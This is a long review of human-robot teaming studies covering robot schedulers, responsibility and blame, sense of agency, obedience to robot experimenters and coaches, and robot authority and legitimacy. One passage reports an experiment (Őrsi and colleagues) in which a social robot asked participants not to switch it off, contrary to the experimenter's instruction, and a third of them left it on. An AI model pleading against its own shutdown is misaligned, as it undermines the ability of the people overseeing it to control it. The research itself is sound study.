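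Afterwards, participants said they would rather work again with a robot that followed their preferences than with one that did not know their preferences. Their least favorite was a robot that went against their preferences. This is weak evidence, because the questions spelled out what the robot had done, and few people would say they prefer a robot that gives them the jobs they dislike. The robot had also asked for their preference before going against it, which may have annoyed them more than the jobs themselves. Participants felt that the robot liked them less in that round than in the one where it ignored their preferences.

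The amount of work also mattered. Participants got an average of 448 seconds of work when the robot went against their preferences, 373 when it followed them and 345 when it ignored them. Most wanted to build, but the human assistant was usually better at building, so the quickest schedules tended to have participants fetch instead. Letting them build therefore often meant giving them less work. On 16 of 21 statements, ratings of the robot and the team tended to rise with the amount of work. The correlation was significant for only four of these, including "I would work with the robot the next time", and all four correlations were weak (r between 0.27 and 0.31).

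A third experiment separated the two influences. Participants went through four rounds in which they got either only jobs they preferred or only jobs they didn't, and either a typical amount of work or about half as much. The team again took about equally long in every round. People rated the robot and the team higher when they got their preferred jobs and also when they had more to do. According to the published p-values, more work improved 12 of the 21 ratings and preferred jobs improved 10. (In the text, the researchers give these two numbers the other way round.)

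Gombolay and colleagues suggest that workers want to be important contributors to their team, and warn that giving a worker her favourite jobs could backfire if it leaves her idle. They did not test workloads heavier than a typical one. They acknowledge that an extreme workload might be worse than idleness, and that workers with chronic fatigue may prefer to wait.

Participants who were busy with jobs they liked also agreed more strongly that the team had worked in the least time possible, although it had not worked any faster. People's impressions are therefore a poor measure of a team's speed. But this effect can't easily explain why the robot's schedules seemed fast in the original workshop, because the robot assigned participants there less work than they assigned themselves.

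These results show that when a robot has full authority, people like some of the ways it uses that authority more than others, and that asking people what they prefer helps only if the robot acts on the answer. The results don't measure what people lose when they can't choose, because nobody in the two later experiments allocated their own jobs.

### Feeling responsible

*Whose Job Is It Anyway?* (Hinds, Roberts and Jones, 2004) tested whether workers feel less responsible for a job when a robot is in charge of it. It was one of the first controlled experiments on robot co-workers. Each of 292 students spent about 20 minutes collecting parts with a partner called Chip. The student read out a list and took the parts from drawers, while Chip said where to find them and carried the bins. Chip was either a man or a robot that the same man operated and spoke for from the next room. About a fifth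 of the students who worked with the robot suspected that it was not autonomous, but excluding them did not change the pattern of results.

The researchers gave the robot, Chip, either a human-like cover with a face, a denim shirt and a baseball cap, or a machine-like cover that was a silver box. Written instructions introduced Chip as the student's subordinate, peer or supervisor. Nothing else about the job changed, so Chip did not allocate any work even when it was called the supervisor.

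To measure reliance, the researchers planted five problems and noted whether students consulted Chip about them. In one, the list called for twelve bright green connectors, but the drawer held only eleven, and Chip could have told the student whether a dark green one would do. Students then saw a fixed score for each bin, between 72% and 100%, and rated how responsible they had felt. They also rated how much credit and blame Chip deserved. These are the averages for the two robots together:

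| Robot's title | Reliance (1 to 5) | Felt responsibility (1 to 7) | Credit to robot (1 to 7) | Blame on robot (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subordinate | 4.51 | 4.94 | 4.47 | 3.13 |
| Peer | 4.60 | 4.80 | 4.39 | 3.07 |
| Supervisor | 4.41 | 4.74 | 4.08 | 3.83 |

Calling the robot a supervisor did not significantly change how much students relied on it or how responsible they felt, but they gave it less credit and more blame. The researchers compare this to the Dilbert cartoons, in which the boss is undeserving and causes most of the problems. They suggest people may resent a supervisor who has no special skill or real power. Students also blamed human supervisors slightly more than human peers (3.50 against 3.12), so they may have been reacting partly to bosses in general.

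Appearance had a clearer effect on felt responsibility. Students felt more responsible with the machine-like robot (5.02) than with the human-like one (4.64), and most responsible when the machine-like robot was their subordinate (5.24). Students who worked with the actual man scored 4.81, between the two robots, so the results don't show that people feel less responsible the more human their partner is. The robots also differed only modestly in human-likeness, rated 3.69 and 2.90 out of 7 in a pilot study, and robots of the 2020s can look and act far more human than either.

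Reliance on the robot and felt responsibility were almost unrelated (r = –0.06). Students could ask the robot about nearly every problem and still feel that the result was up to them. But nearly all of them relied on it heavily, so a correlation would have been hard to detect. The task was also easy and safe. Hinds and colleagues argue that people who feel responsible will look harder for solutions and avoid mishaps, but they did not test whether students who felt more responsible did better work.

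### Blame for bad advice

Experiments on blame mostly use described cases or computers, so they are weaker evidence about working beside a physical robot. In *Following wrong suggestions*, Beretta, Zancanaro and Lepri (2019) gave participants scenarios in which they followed a suggestion and got a bad outcome. Participants felt less responsible for the wrong choice when the suggestion came from an intelligent machine than from a human expert.

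More recent work on software found the opposite. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports four studies in which people held a human team member more responsible when the other member was an AI rather than another human. In one study, 602 people considered misconduct or errors in bank loan processing. In the more harmful version, they rated the human about 14 points more responsible on a 100-point scale when the teammate was an AI. The proposed explanation is that people see the AI as having less autonomy, so the human seems more answerable.

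The two results may differ because participants in the 2019 scenarios had followed a specific suggestion, so they could point to where the mistake came from. In a team that divides the work, the AI may not have told the human to do anything. A tendency to excuse oneself but not others doesn't explain the difference, because the 2026 effect also appeared when people judged themselves. If the first explanation is right, a worker who follows a robot's explicit order may feel less responsible for the result than one who works alongside the robot, but neither study tested this.

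*I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021) found that people blamed robots more than humans for giving moral advice. When the advice was to do nothing, average blame was 5.26 for a robot and 3.39 for a human. The gap was smaller when the advice was to act (4.16 against 3.30), but it was inconclusive whether the type of advice mattered.

In *The Power of Advice*, Hanson, Starr and colleagues (2024) found that 555 people blamed advisers much as if the advisers had made the decision themselves. A second experiment with 1,326 people added a human or robot who had to decide whether to follow the advice. People penalised deciders who ignored it, especially robots that ignored a human. The penalty gives a human decider a reason to defer even when she doubts the advice. If she follows a robot's advice and things go wrong, the robot can share the blame, but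 if she overrules it, she may get extra blame for not listening.

### Feeling in control

The sense of agency is psychologists' term for the feeling that one's own actions bring about events. It is related to felt responsibility, but someone can lack a sense of agency and still accept responsibility for what happened. In *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency*, Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues (2020) report that people feel less agency in a task with a robot when they see the robot as acting intentionally.

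The effect of appearance is less clear. Hinds and colleagues had found that people felt more responsible with the more machine-like robot. But in *Modulations of one's sense of agency during human–machine interactions*, where 28 people did a reaction task with another person, a humanoid robot or a servomotor (a bare electric motor), their sense of agency dropped sharply with the motor, even though few people would think a motor has intentions. The researchers inferred sense of agency from how people judged the delay between an action and its result, which may not match how responsible people say they feel.

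A person may lose some of her sense of agency even if she makes all the decisions. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) reports two studies in which people gave commands to a computer. They had no instinctive sense of agency over the results, which matches earlier findings about people who give commands to other people. So someone who feels less in control when working with a robot may feel that way because the robot carried out the action, not because it chose the action.

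People may also disengage earlier when they work with a robot than when they work with a human. An exploratory analysis in *Investigating the role of sensorimotor versus contextual cues* (2026) suggests this, based on brain activity recorded while people acted jointly with a humanoid robot or a human. A worker who stops paying attention once her part is done would find it harder to take over, but the analysis did not test that.

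People may care more about who controls the robot than about how much it decides. In *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), 21 people answered a survey about household robots, which most had never used. They expected to lose more agency if a third party programmed or operated the robot than if it acted autonomously, and they cared more about keeping their agency when a task seemed risky. In a factory the third party would usually be the employer, so a worker might feel less in control when management has set up the robot's schedule than when she has programmed an equally autonomous robot herself. But the survey was small and asked about imaginary robots. In a review of the field, *Human Autonomy and Sense of Agency in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), Glawe, Schmeckel and colleagues call for studies that follow people over time outside the laboratory.

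## Obeying a robot's orders, and what its body adds

People who follow a robot's schedule rarely have to continue with something they want to stop. To test obedience when they do, researchers have borrowed the design of Milgram's shock experiments, which he ran at Yale in the early 1960s. Participants were told to give a man a stronger electric shock each time he made a mistake in a learning task. The man was an actor, and the shocks were fake. When a participant wanted to stop, the experimenter told him to continue, and used a firmer prompt each time he objected. Milgram recorded how far each participant went before refusing for good. Because the prompts came from a fixed list, everyone faced much the same pressure, and later researchers could give a similar list to a robot.

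Most robot studies use boring tasks instead of shocks, which is more ethical and has two other advantages. Renaming files is closer than operating a shock machine to the work a robot supervisor might assign. Participants also have little reason to doubt that the task is unpleasant, whereas those in a shock experiment may continue because they suspect the shocks are fake.

### Renaming files

In the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014), James Young and Derek Cormier describe the file-renaming experiment their group ran at the University of Manitoba in 2013. Participants changed the endings of image files from .jpg to .png, supposedly to produce examples for a machine learning system. The sets grew from 10 files to 5,000, and participants did not know how many sets there would be. The researchers asked them for as much data as they could give, but told them three times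 that they were free to leave.

The experimenter in the room was either a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat or a Nao, a humanoid robot 58 cm tall with a childlike voice. When participants tried to quit, the experimenter first said, "Please continue. We need more data." If they insisted, the experimenter said that there was not enough data yet, then that it was essential to continue, and finally that the experiment required it. If they gave in and tried to quit again later, the prompts started from the beginning. The session ended after 80 minutes, or earlier if they kept refusing through all the prompts.

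The man had more authority than the robot in Young and Cormier's study, with 86% of his participants staying to the end compared with 46% of the robot's. The robot's share was still well above what Young and Cormier had expected, because they thought people would follow the man and more or less ignore the robot. Participants who argued with the robot treated it like a person and even proposed compromises.

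The robot and human experimenters also differed in how they replied and in what participants were told about them. According to passages from the paper quoted by IEEE Spectrum, a hidden operator controlled the robot and gave less varied replies than the actor who played the human experimenter. The researchers warned participants that the robot needed "thinking time", which gave the operator a chance to react. Slow and repetitive replies may have weakened the robot's authority. But the researchers also told participants that they were helping the engineering department test a highly advanced robot. Unlike people with the human experimenter, participants who found the files pointless could still have stayed to help with that test.

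In 2016, Geiskkovitch and colleagues extended the comparison to robots with other bodies. They found that 46% of participants obeyed the Nao, 38% obeyed a disc-shaped robot like a vacuum cleaner, and 50% obeyed a computer server with lights and sounds, compared with 86% who obeyed a human. The figures for the Nao and the human exactly match those from 2013. They probably come from the same sessions and, if so, don't independently confirm the earlier result.

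The differences between the robots are too small to interpret. Geiskkovitch, Seo and Young (2015) had already compared robots with different bodies in *Autonomy, Embodiment, and Obedience to Robots*, with 32 participants in total. In groups that small, a gap of 12 percentage points is one or two people. They found no effect of the body and suggested that obedience may depend more on how much authority people think the robot has. That is plausible, but it rests on a correlation. People who have just renamed files for 80 minutes at a robot's request may decide that it had authority because that helps them make sense of what they did.

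### Shocks and supervision in Poland

In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, the Polish researchers Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) had either a professor or a humanoid robot tell people to give shocks to someone in the next room. They used a milder version of Milgram's procedure. Science in Poland explains that researchers may now repeat such experiments only up to a supposed 150 volts, or ten buttons, and must look after participants' mental state afterwards. Two of the 20 people in each group withdrew, Science in Poland reports, so obedience was 90% for both the robot and the professor.

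Two years later, the group tested a boring task in *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* (Maj, Grzyb and colleagues, 2025). People changed files under the supervision of a human or of Pepper, a humanoid robot about twice as tall as a Nao. This time the robot did worse than the human, though by much less than in Manitoba.

| Experiment | Task | Obeyed the robot | Obeyed the human |
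|---|---|---|---|
| Cormier and colleagues, 2013 | Renaming files | 46% | 86% |
| Grzyb and colleagues, 2023 | Giving apparent shocks | 90% | 90% |
| Maj and colleagues, 2025 | Renaming files | 63% | 75% |

People probably obeyed the robot more often in the shock procedure than in the file-renaming task because the shock procedure was much easier to finish, rather than because they were more willing to hurt someone than to rename files. Pressing ten buttons takes little time and gives a participant few chances to reconsider, while 80 minutes of renaming files gives many. Nearly everyone obeyed the professor, so there was also little room for the robot to get more obedience.

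These groups were also small, with 18 of 20 people obeying in each, so the true gap could be as large as about 20 percentage points in either direction. The 2023 result therefore fits the 12-point gap that Maj and colleagues found, and the two Polish results may not disagree. But the 2023 result is hard to reconcile with the 40-point gap in Manitoba.

The gap between the two file experiments has several possible causes, and no study has tried to separate them. The experiments used different robots in different countries, and they were twelve years apart, during which robots became more familiar. The timing of the prompts may also have mattered. SWPS University, where the Polish researchers work, reports that the supervisor urged people on after they paused for ten seconds. In Manitoba, the prompts began only when somebody tried to quit. People who have paused are probably easier to keep going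 than people who have decided to quit.

People who stayed with the Polish robot took 82 seconds per file on average, compared with 23 seconds under the human supervisor, according to SWPS University. That is about 44 files an hour instead of 157. The human's group worked more than three times as fast, but an employer who looked only at obedience rates would miss this, because the robot's rate was only slightly lower. The Manitoba percentages have the same limit, since they measure only whether people stayed in their seats, which a reluctant worker can do with little effort.

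### A coach that urged people to keep practising

Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, gave people a harder task and a better reason to stay. In their first study, 60 people from a US university searched blurry radar images for four types of hostile vehicle among similar-looking ones. They believed they were practising for a test. A coach called Alex announced how many targets they had found in each image. After every 25 images, the computer also showed a made-up score, always slightly above the 850 points they supposedly needed to pass.

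A participant who felt ready could press a button to move on to the test. The first four times she pressed it, the coach urged her to keep practising, however well she had performed. It first asked her to continue, then told her that her performance could be improved. The third time it called her performance adequate, and the fourth time sufficient, but it still urged more practice, which it called "absolutely essential" the fourth time. She could ignore each prompt and press the button again. On the fifth press the practice ended, and the experimenter came back to explain that there was no test.

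The coach was either a woman, a Nao robot or a Roomba robot vacuum disguised with a plastic shell and a webcam. Half the participants had the coach beside them, and half saw it on live video from the next room. Each combination of coach and setting had ten participants. Both robots used the same synthetic voice, and a program controlled their responses to events in the task, without a hidden operator. The woman followed the same script and, like the robots, did not answer questions outside it.

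Haring and colleagues measured compliance as the time from the first request to move on until the fifth. Their second study tested 91 cadets at the US Air Force Academy, with every coach in the room. It also added a Baxter, a humanoid robot about six feet tall. The human-likeness scores come from a database that rates robots from 0 to 100 by features such as faces, arms and skin.

| Coach | Human-likeness | Compliance in study 1 | Compliance in study 2 |
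|---|---|---|---|
| Human | – | 1,292 s | 1,656 s |
| Nao | 45.9 | 574 s | 527 s |
| Modified Roomba | 0.4 | 588 s | 685 s |
| Baxter | 27.3 | Not used | 469 s |

People kept practising for about ten more minutes when a robot urged them to, and for more than twice that long when a human did. The differences between the robots were not statistically significant in either study. Before the first prompt, participants in study 1 worked for about the same time and with about the same accuracy whichever coach they had, so the groups seem to have started out alike.

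People in both studies also kept working properly. They detected targets as accurately with a robot coach as with a human, and the cadets spent longer on each image with the Nao than with the human (18.5 seconds against 14.1). By contrast, people worked slowly under the Polish robot. This may be because the coached participants believed the practice would help them pass a test, whereas changing files helped only the researchers.

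That same belief makes the result harder to interpret. A coach who tells a trainee that her performance could be improved is advising her on whether she is ready, and she may comply because she wants to pass. Compliance depends mainly on authority only for the last two prompts, in which the coach concedes that she is good enough. The total time combines both kinds of compliance. Some participants said afterwards that the coach's feedback had not helped them much. Haring and colleagues suggest that this weakened the robots' claim to expertise, while social norms may have protected the human coach's.

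The totals may also be too low. Haring and colleagues dropped seven people from study 1 because they did not finish within the hour. People who kept obeying the coach were more likely to run out of time, so the exclusions may have removed some of the most compliant participants. The paper does not report which coaches the seven had.

The researchers chose cadets because military training emphasises obedience. Cadets complied with the robots for about as long as civilians did, averaging 561 seconds against 581, but they complied with the human for about six minutes longer. Haring and colleagues did not test the two studies against each other, because the designs differed, and they regard the results as broadly similar. However, the human coach in study 2 was a fourth-year cadet, and most people in the participant pool were in their first year. If they saw her as a superior, she had an authority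 over them that no robot in the study had. Training in a chain of command might then make people more obedient to members of that chain but not to machines.

Each study also used one woman as its only human coach, and the coach in study 1 was one of the researchers. The gap between humans and robots is large and appeared with both coaches, so it is unlikely to be due to one coach's personality. A less convincing coach could easily change the size of the gap.

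The researchers learned little from the participants' personalities. In study 1, more conscientious people practised longer for the robots (r = 0.37), and the researchers wondered whether a robot engages people's work ethic but not their wish to get along with others. Among the cadets, there was almost no correlation (r = 0.03). The researchers also describe the personality results differently in their closing discussion than in their tables, so neither is a good basis for predicting who will obey.

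### Being in the room

Studies of embodiment can compare a robot in the room with the same robot on a screen, or a robot with an animated character or voice that has no physical body. Haring and colleagues made the first comparison. People practised for 936 seconds with a coach beside them and for 700 seconds with one on live video. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054), but just reached it when the researchers allowed for how long each person had practised before the first prompt (p = 0.047).

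They call this a weak effect, because presence accounted for only about 7% of the variation in compliance. A third more time is not a small difference in practice, but people varied too much for a sample of 60 to establish it firmly. Both averages also include results for the human coach, and the study had too few people per group to show whether presence helps a robot as much as it helps a person. Milgram had already found that people comply more with an authority who is physically close, so the effect may have little to do with robots in particular.

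An earlier experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues (2011) found a clearer difference when the request was strange. According to Haring and colleagues' summary, people were more likely to throw books into a rubbish bin when the robot asking them was physically present than when they saw it on video. An odd request, unlike a request to keep practising, makes people wonder whether it is intended. Sharing a room with the robot may make the request harder to dismiss as a glitch. Neither experiment tested this explanation, but it would account for why physical presence had a strong effect when the request was odd and a faint one when it was to keep practising.

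But people can also obey an agent that has no physical body. Schneeberger and colleagues (2019) had either an animated character on a screen or a human on video chat tell people to carry out up to 18 increasingly embarrassing tasks, such as galloping like a horse. In each group, about 45% completed all the tasks. Because the human was also on a screen, they lacked one advantage that a human experimenter normally has over software, which is being in the room. People may give in less to anyone who isn't physically present, which would have narrowed the gap between the human and the character. Checking this would require a third group with a human in the room.

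### Looks, gestures and height

Human-like looks alone seem to add little. The Roomba, with a human-likeness score close to zero, kept people practising as long as the Nao did, and slightly longer in study 2. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (McClurg, 2025) cites several other experiments that varied a robot's human-likeness and found no significant effect on compliance.

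The same review reports one contrary result. Agrawal and Williams (2018) posted a PR2, the type of robot used in the Lego workshop, as a guard at the exit of a building. About 60% of people followed its instructions, and those who thought it more human-like obeyed more often. But this compares people by their impressions of the robot, and obeying it may have shaped those impressions, since people who have just obeyed a machine have a reason to see it as somewhat like a person.

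Behaviour appears to matter more than looks. Chidambaram and colleagues (2012), as reported by Haring and colleagues, found that people complied more with a robot's suggestions when it used its body, by moving closer, looking at them and gesturing, than when it used only its voice. The finding concerns suggestions, not orders, but it fits Haring and colleagues' own result. Their Nao and Roomba had the same voice, spoke the same words and moved about equally little, and the researchers think participants may have credited both with similar minds for that reason.

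How a robot speaks may also affect whether people obey it. According to McClurg, changing a robot's tone from factual to playful had no significant effect by itself, but people complied more when the tone suited the seriousness of the task. Another experiment found that men complied more often with a robot that had a female-sounding voice, while women showed no such difference. If voice does affect compliance, an experimenter who gives a taller robot a deeper voice can't tell whether height or voice caused the result.

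Whole robots are hard to compare because they differ in several ways at once. Baxter was meant to show whether a big robot is more imposing than a small one. People obeyed it for the shortest time of all, though the difference was not significant. But Baxter is both much taller and less human-like than the Nao, and if both features matter, their effects could have cancelled out. Comparing robots with people is harder still, because a human coach differs from a Nao in size, face, voice and much else. The human advantage of ten minutes or more could come from any combination of these differences, and no one knows how much of it a robot could gain with better gestures or a more natural voice.

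A cleaner method is to vary one feature of one robot. Bainbridge and colleagues varied presence, and Chidambaram and colleagues varied gestures. In *A Matter of Height*, Faber, Grishko and colleagues (2025) varied height. They built a small service table on wheels, with no face or voice, from stackable modules. Adding one module raised it from 95 to 132 cm without changing its shape, colour or materials.

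Each of 44 students first did a ten-minute computer task. The researcher then said the experiment was over and left to fetch the approval for the student's course credits. While the student waited in an armchair, the table rolled in carrying a tablet with an invitation to volunteer to fill in a 300-question questionnaire. She could stop after every 25 questions. A researcher drove the table by remote control.

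About as many students picked up the tablet from the short table (17 of 22) as from the tall one (15 of 22). But they answered more questions for the short table, an average of 133 compared with 81. They also reported less discomfort with it (1.9 compared with 2.7 on a scale from 1 to 9) and more often described it in positive terms such as "cute". Taller people tend to get more compliance, so if students had treated the tables like people, we would expect them to have answered more questions for the tall one.

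The evidence is weaker than the gap suggests. Faber and colleagues report p = 0.05 for the number of questions, but their test statistic (F = 4.00, with 1 and 40 degrees of freedom) corresponds to a value slightly above 0.05, which misses the usual threshold. None of the students mentioned height when they explained why they had helped. They said they wanted to be useful or were curious, and those who stopped early had practical reasons, such as an exam to study for. The researchers tested only two heights, and everybody was sitting down, so the taller table may have bothered people because it reached their eye level.

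Earlier work on height also gave mixed results. Faber and colleagues cite an experiment with telepresence robots, which are screens on wheels that let a distant person take part in a meeting. When the robot was shorter than the participant, its operator had less authority. In that experiment, however, a human was speaking through the robot, and its height stood in for hers. With an autonomous robot, people may care more about whether it feels safe. This would explain both results, but testing it would require an experiment that presents the same robot to some people as a remote colleague and to others as autonomous.

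Asking people to volunteer is also different from ordering them to do something. A short, likeable table may be good at getting favours, but a short robot would not necessarily be good at stopping a worker from walking into a dangerous area.

### The people behind the robot

People who obeyed the robot in these experiments may really have been obeying the researchers who had invited them to take part, a possibility the Manitoba group itself raised. *Authoritative Robots* notes that researchers often give a robot authority by linking it closely to a particular authority figure. In the Manitoba experiment, the researchers had already told participants that they wanted as much data as possible, so when the robot asked for more, it could have been passing on their request.

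The researchers had also told participants that they could leave whenever they wanted. Many participants pointed this out when they argued with the robot, and some of them still went on. If they were obeying the researchers, they gave more weight to what the researchers seemed to want than to what they had said. That is possible, since people often suspect that a polite offer to let them leave is not quite sincere, but it slightly complicates the objection.

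Geiskkovitch and colleagues found that how autonomous the robot seemed made no difference, which is evidence against the idea that people defer to whoever is operating the robot. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that they defer to the university, because an autonomous robot in a university laboratory also belongs to the university.

Haring and colleagues went further, using robots that needed no operator and having the experimenter leave the room before practice began. She kept watching through a webcam, but participants behaved as if they did not know, and some talked back to the robot in strong language. Still, the researchers call the experimenter the "true" authority. She had introduced the robot coach as someone who would help, so any authority it had came from her.

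The experimenter's authority backed the human coach and the robots alike, so it can't easily explain why people practised so much longer for the human coach. The coach's identity clearly mattered, but the experimenter's authority could still explain the ten minutes that people gave the robots. To find out how much of that time was due to the robot itself, the researchers would have needed a group without any coach, in which the same four prompts appeared as text on the screen. If that group had also practised for ten more minutes, the robot would have added nothing. Haring and colleagues propose a condition without a visible or audible coach for future work, and point out that even there the experimenter would probably exert some pressure.

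The robot and the professor got equal results in the Polish shock experiment. This fits the objection that people were obeying the institution, since it would not then matter much who spoke for it. It fits equally well with a less interesting explanation, that almost anybody could have got people to press ten buttons.

Faber and colleagues came closest to taking the experimenter out of the situation. The official task was over and the researcher had left, yet 32 of 44 students picked up the tablet. However, they had not yet received their credits and were still in the laboratory, where the researcher had told them that they might meet robots. Some may have guessed that the questionnaire was part of the study. The design also removed the order along with the experimenter's pressure, so it shows that people do favours for a robot but doesn't show whether they obey its orders.

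The most direct test of a robot's authority is to set it against a human's. McClurg reports that Sembroski and colleagues found people more likely to comply with a robot when they thought it had more authority than the experimenter. This suggests that people can rank a robot above the human in the room and don't always see it as just a messenger. But giving a robot the title of leader can backfire.

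In a factory or a hospital, a robot that gives orders will nearly always do so for a manager. Obeying her through the robot is normal there, even if it would be a flaw in an experiment. Whether workers are obeying the manager or the robot itself matters when the robot's orders conflict with what the manager wants. A worker who treats the robot as her messenger will stop following it once he learns that she disagrees, but one who has come to obey the robot itself may carry on. So far, hardly any of these experiments have put people in that situation.

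## Titles, rewards and the right to lead

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people defer more to a robot that is in charge than to one they treat as a messenger for whoever is. This is partly because researchers mean different things by being in charge. Formal authority comes from a role or title, such as supervisor or experimenter. Real authority is control over rewards and penalties that matter to the other person, such as a bonus or a dismissal. Legitimacy is the followers' belief that the leader has a right to lead. An owner's nephew who takes over a factory has the title and controls the payroll from his first day, but the workers may never accept that he has a right to run it.

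A title alone may have little effect on how much people rely on a robot. In a 2004 experiment by Hinds and colleagues, students relied on a robot supervisor about as much as on a robot subordinate. Later researchers gave their robots more than a title.

### Pepper as experimenter and as helper

Saunderson and Nejat (2021), in *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, studied formal and real authority in one experiment. They used a physical Pepper, the humanoid robot model that later supervised the file task in Poland. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* reports that 32 people aged 18 to 41 took part, and the researchers randomly assigned half to each of the robot's two roles.

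For half of the participants, the robot Pepper was the experimenter. When a participant knocked, Pepper called them in, asked them to close the door and offered them a seat. No one else was in the room. Saunderson watched through a camera and saw that most people looked uncomfortable for the first 30 seconds to two minutes. For the other half, Saunderson was the experimenter, and he told participants that Pepper was just there to help.

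The tasks tested memory and attention and were hard enough that people might welcome a hint. Participants gave an answer, heard Pepper's suggestion and then gave a final answer, so the researchers could see how much the suggestion influenced them. Each participant did a set of three tasks twice. According to the University of Toronto's *If robots need to persuade humans, they shouldn't resemble authority figures*, Pepper offered money for correct answers the first time and financial penalties for wrong ones the second.

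Pepper was more persuasive as a helper than as the experimenter. Popular Science reports that its success rate as a helper was about 60% with both men and women. As the experimenter, its rate was about 45% with women and 25% with men. If there were as many men as women in each group, being in charge lowered Pepper's overall success rate by about 25 percentage points, or two fifths.

It is not quite clear what these percentages measure. Popular Science describes them as shares of people persuaded, but it also reports that most people who met Pepper as the experimenter were changing their answers to fit its hints by the end. The two statements fit together better if the percentages measure how far people moved towards the suggestion. In that case, someone who first answers 20, hears Pepper suggest 30 and settles on 26 is 60% persuaded.

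The gap between the roles is large, but each role had only 16 participants. The difference between men and women is much less certain. It may be based on about eight men and eight women who met Pepper as the experimenter, and a few stubborn men could have produced it.

The experiment also did not test a human adviser in Pepper's place. Saunderson and Nejat call the result contrary to what one would expect between humans, but that expectation comes from other studies with different tasks. People might have resisted a human experimenter too, if he kept suggesting answers to his own test.

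### Rewards and penalties

Pepper persuaded people more when it offered rewards than when it threatened penalties. Saunderson and Nejat explain this with prospect theory, an account of how people choose under risk. According to the theory, people tend to play safe when they stand to gain and to gamble when they stand to lose. A simplified version gives each amount of money $x$ a subjective value:

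$$v(x)=\begin{cases}\sqrt{x} & \text{if } x\ge 0\\ -2\sqrt{-x} & \text{if } x<0\end{cases}$$

Under this formula, a sure gain of \$5 has a value of 2.24 and an even chance of winning \$10 has a value of 1.58, so a person takes the sure \$5. A sure loss of \$5 has a value of –4.47 and an even chance of losing \$10 has a value of –3.16, so the same person prefers to gamble. If people feel that following Pepper is the safe option and trusting their own memory is the gamble, they should follow Pepper more when they can win money than when they can lose it.

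The theory fits the result if people saw Pepper's suggestions as the safer option, but Saunderson and Nejat infer this from the result itself. Someone meeting a social robot for the first time might equally see its advice as the riskier option, in which case the theory predicts the opposite. People may also have just disliked a robot that threatened to take their money.

The order of the two sets may also have affected the results. If everyone did the reward set first, as the University of Toronto's account implies, participants were more practised and more tired by the time they faced penalties. They had also spent more time forming an opinion of Pepper's hints.

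Pepper's real authority was also limited. It offered money for correct answers, so participants lost nothing by ignoring a bad hint. A boss who can cut a worker's bonus for disobedience has more power. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a robot could buy or force compliance.

### Why people resisted the robot in charge

Saunderson and Nejat offer three explanations for why Pepper had less influence as the experimenter. People may not have accepted it as a legitimate authority, they may have found its behaviour dominant, or they may have felt it threatened their autonomy. The experiment did not test these explanations against each other, although their predictions differ.

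Saunderson told Popular Science that a legitimate authority needs a shared identity with the people it leads, and their trust. Pepper had neither, since it is a machine and most participants were probably meeting a social robot for the first time. But the same was true when it was the helper, so the explanation works only if people demand more from a leader than from a helper. That seems plausible, since someone might accept a hint from a stranger but want to know why a stranger is running the test. If this is right, giving people a good reason why the robot is in charge should restore much of its influence.

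Participants described the authoritative Pepper as "inhuman" and "creepy", according to Cosmos' *Beware the robot bearing gifts*. These words at best weakly support the second explanation, because they describe strangeness more than dominance. A direct test would keep Pepper in charge and vary only its manner. If dominance was the problem, a warm and modest robot experimenter should persuade people as well as a robot helper does.

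The argument that robots threaten people's autonomy rests mainly on the men in Saunderson's study. He cites a review of 70 studies which found that men tend to defy authority figures more, and suggests that the men in his study may have felt threatened by the robot. He calls this speculative, and it also depends on the shaky difference between men and women. Pepper took no decision away from anyone, since participants always chose the final answer. In the Lego workshop, people had no say over their work when the robot allocated it, yet they liked that arrangement best. So people do not always mind losing autonomy. They may care more about keeping their own judgement than about keeping control of a planning chore.

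Another explanation has nothing to do with robots. Helpers naturally give hints, but it is odd for an experimenter to set a memory test and then suggest the answers. Participants may have suspected that Pepper, as the experimenter, was testing whether it could mislead them. The human experimenter may also have helped the peer robot, since his introduction gave people a reason to think its hints were useful. If so, the comparison was partly between a robot with a human's backing and a robot without it.

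### When a human and a robot disagree

In *Should I Follow the Human, or Follow the Robot?*, Hou, Lee and Jung (2023) had people choose between a human's advice and a robot's. The one with power had more influence, so a robot in power could influence people more than a human could.

Saunderson and Nejat asked a different question. Their participants weighed Pepper's suggestion against their own answer, and could reject it without siding with anyone else. Someone whose two advisers disagree needs a reason to prefer one of them, and power can be that reason. She may take power as a sign of greater competence, or she may think it wiser not to oppose whoever is in charge. Either reason could lead her to follow a robot even if she doesn't like it being in power.

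The other human may also make the robot's power easier to accept, because a colleague who goes along with the arrangement gives a participant some evidence that it is normal. Participants who were alone with Pepper had no such evidence, and Saunderson describes them looking around for the missing person.

People sometimes follow a robot's request over the instruction of a human with formal authority, even when the robot has no power. In *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024) told 106 people to turn off a social robot at the end of a session. When the time came, the robot asked them not to, and a third of them left it on.

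In an earlier experiment that Őrsi and colleagues describe, the experimenter only told people they could switch the robot off if they wanted to. About a third left it on when it protested. The explicit instruction therefore made no visible difference, although this compares separate experiments. Participants also lose very little by leaving a robot on, so the result may reflect politeness or pity for the robot more than beliefs about who has the right to give orders.

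Őrsi and colleagues also varied rank. Some participants had worked with the robot as its peer and others as its superior, while a control group had not depended on its work. The researchers had expected peers to grant the request more often, but the effect they report is on speed. People who had been the robot's superior were quicker to refuse and slower to agree. The researchers did not include a robot superior because, they argued, robots could not yet have power over humans in situations that require choosing between workable alternatives.

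### Giving people a reason

*Why Don't People Follow Robot Leaders?* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of legitimacy. It reports three preregistered experiments, meaning the researchers recorded their hypotheses and analyses in advance, with 431 participants in total. Participants made allocation decisions online when the best allocation was uncertain. The leader controlled the final decision and the bonuses. The robot was mostly virtual, so the results apply less directly to a physically present robot.

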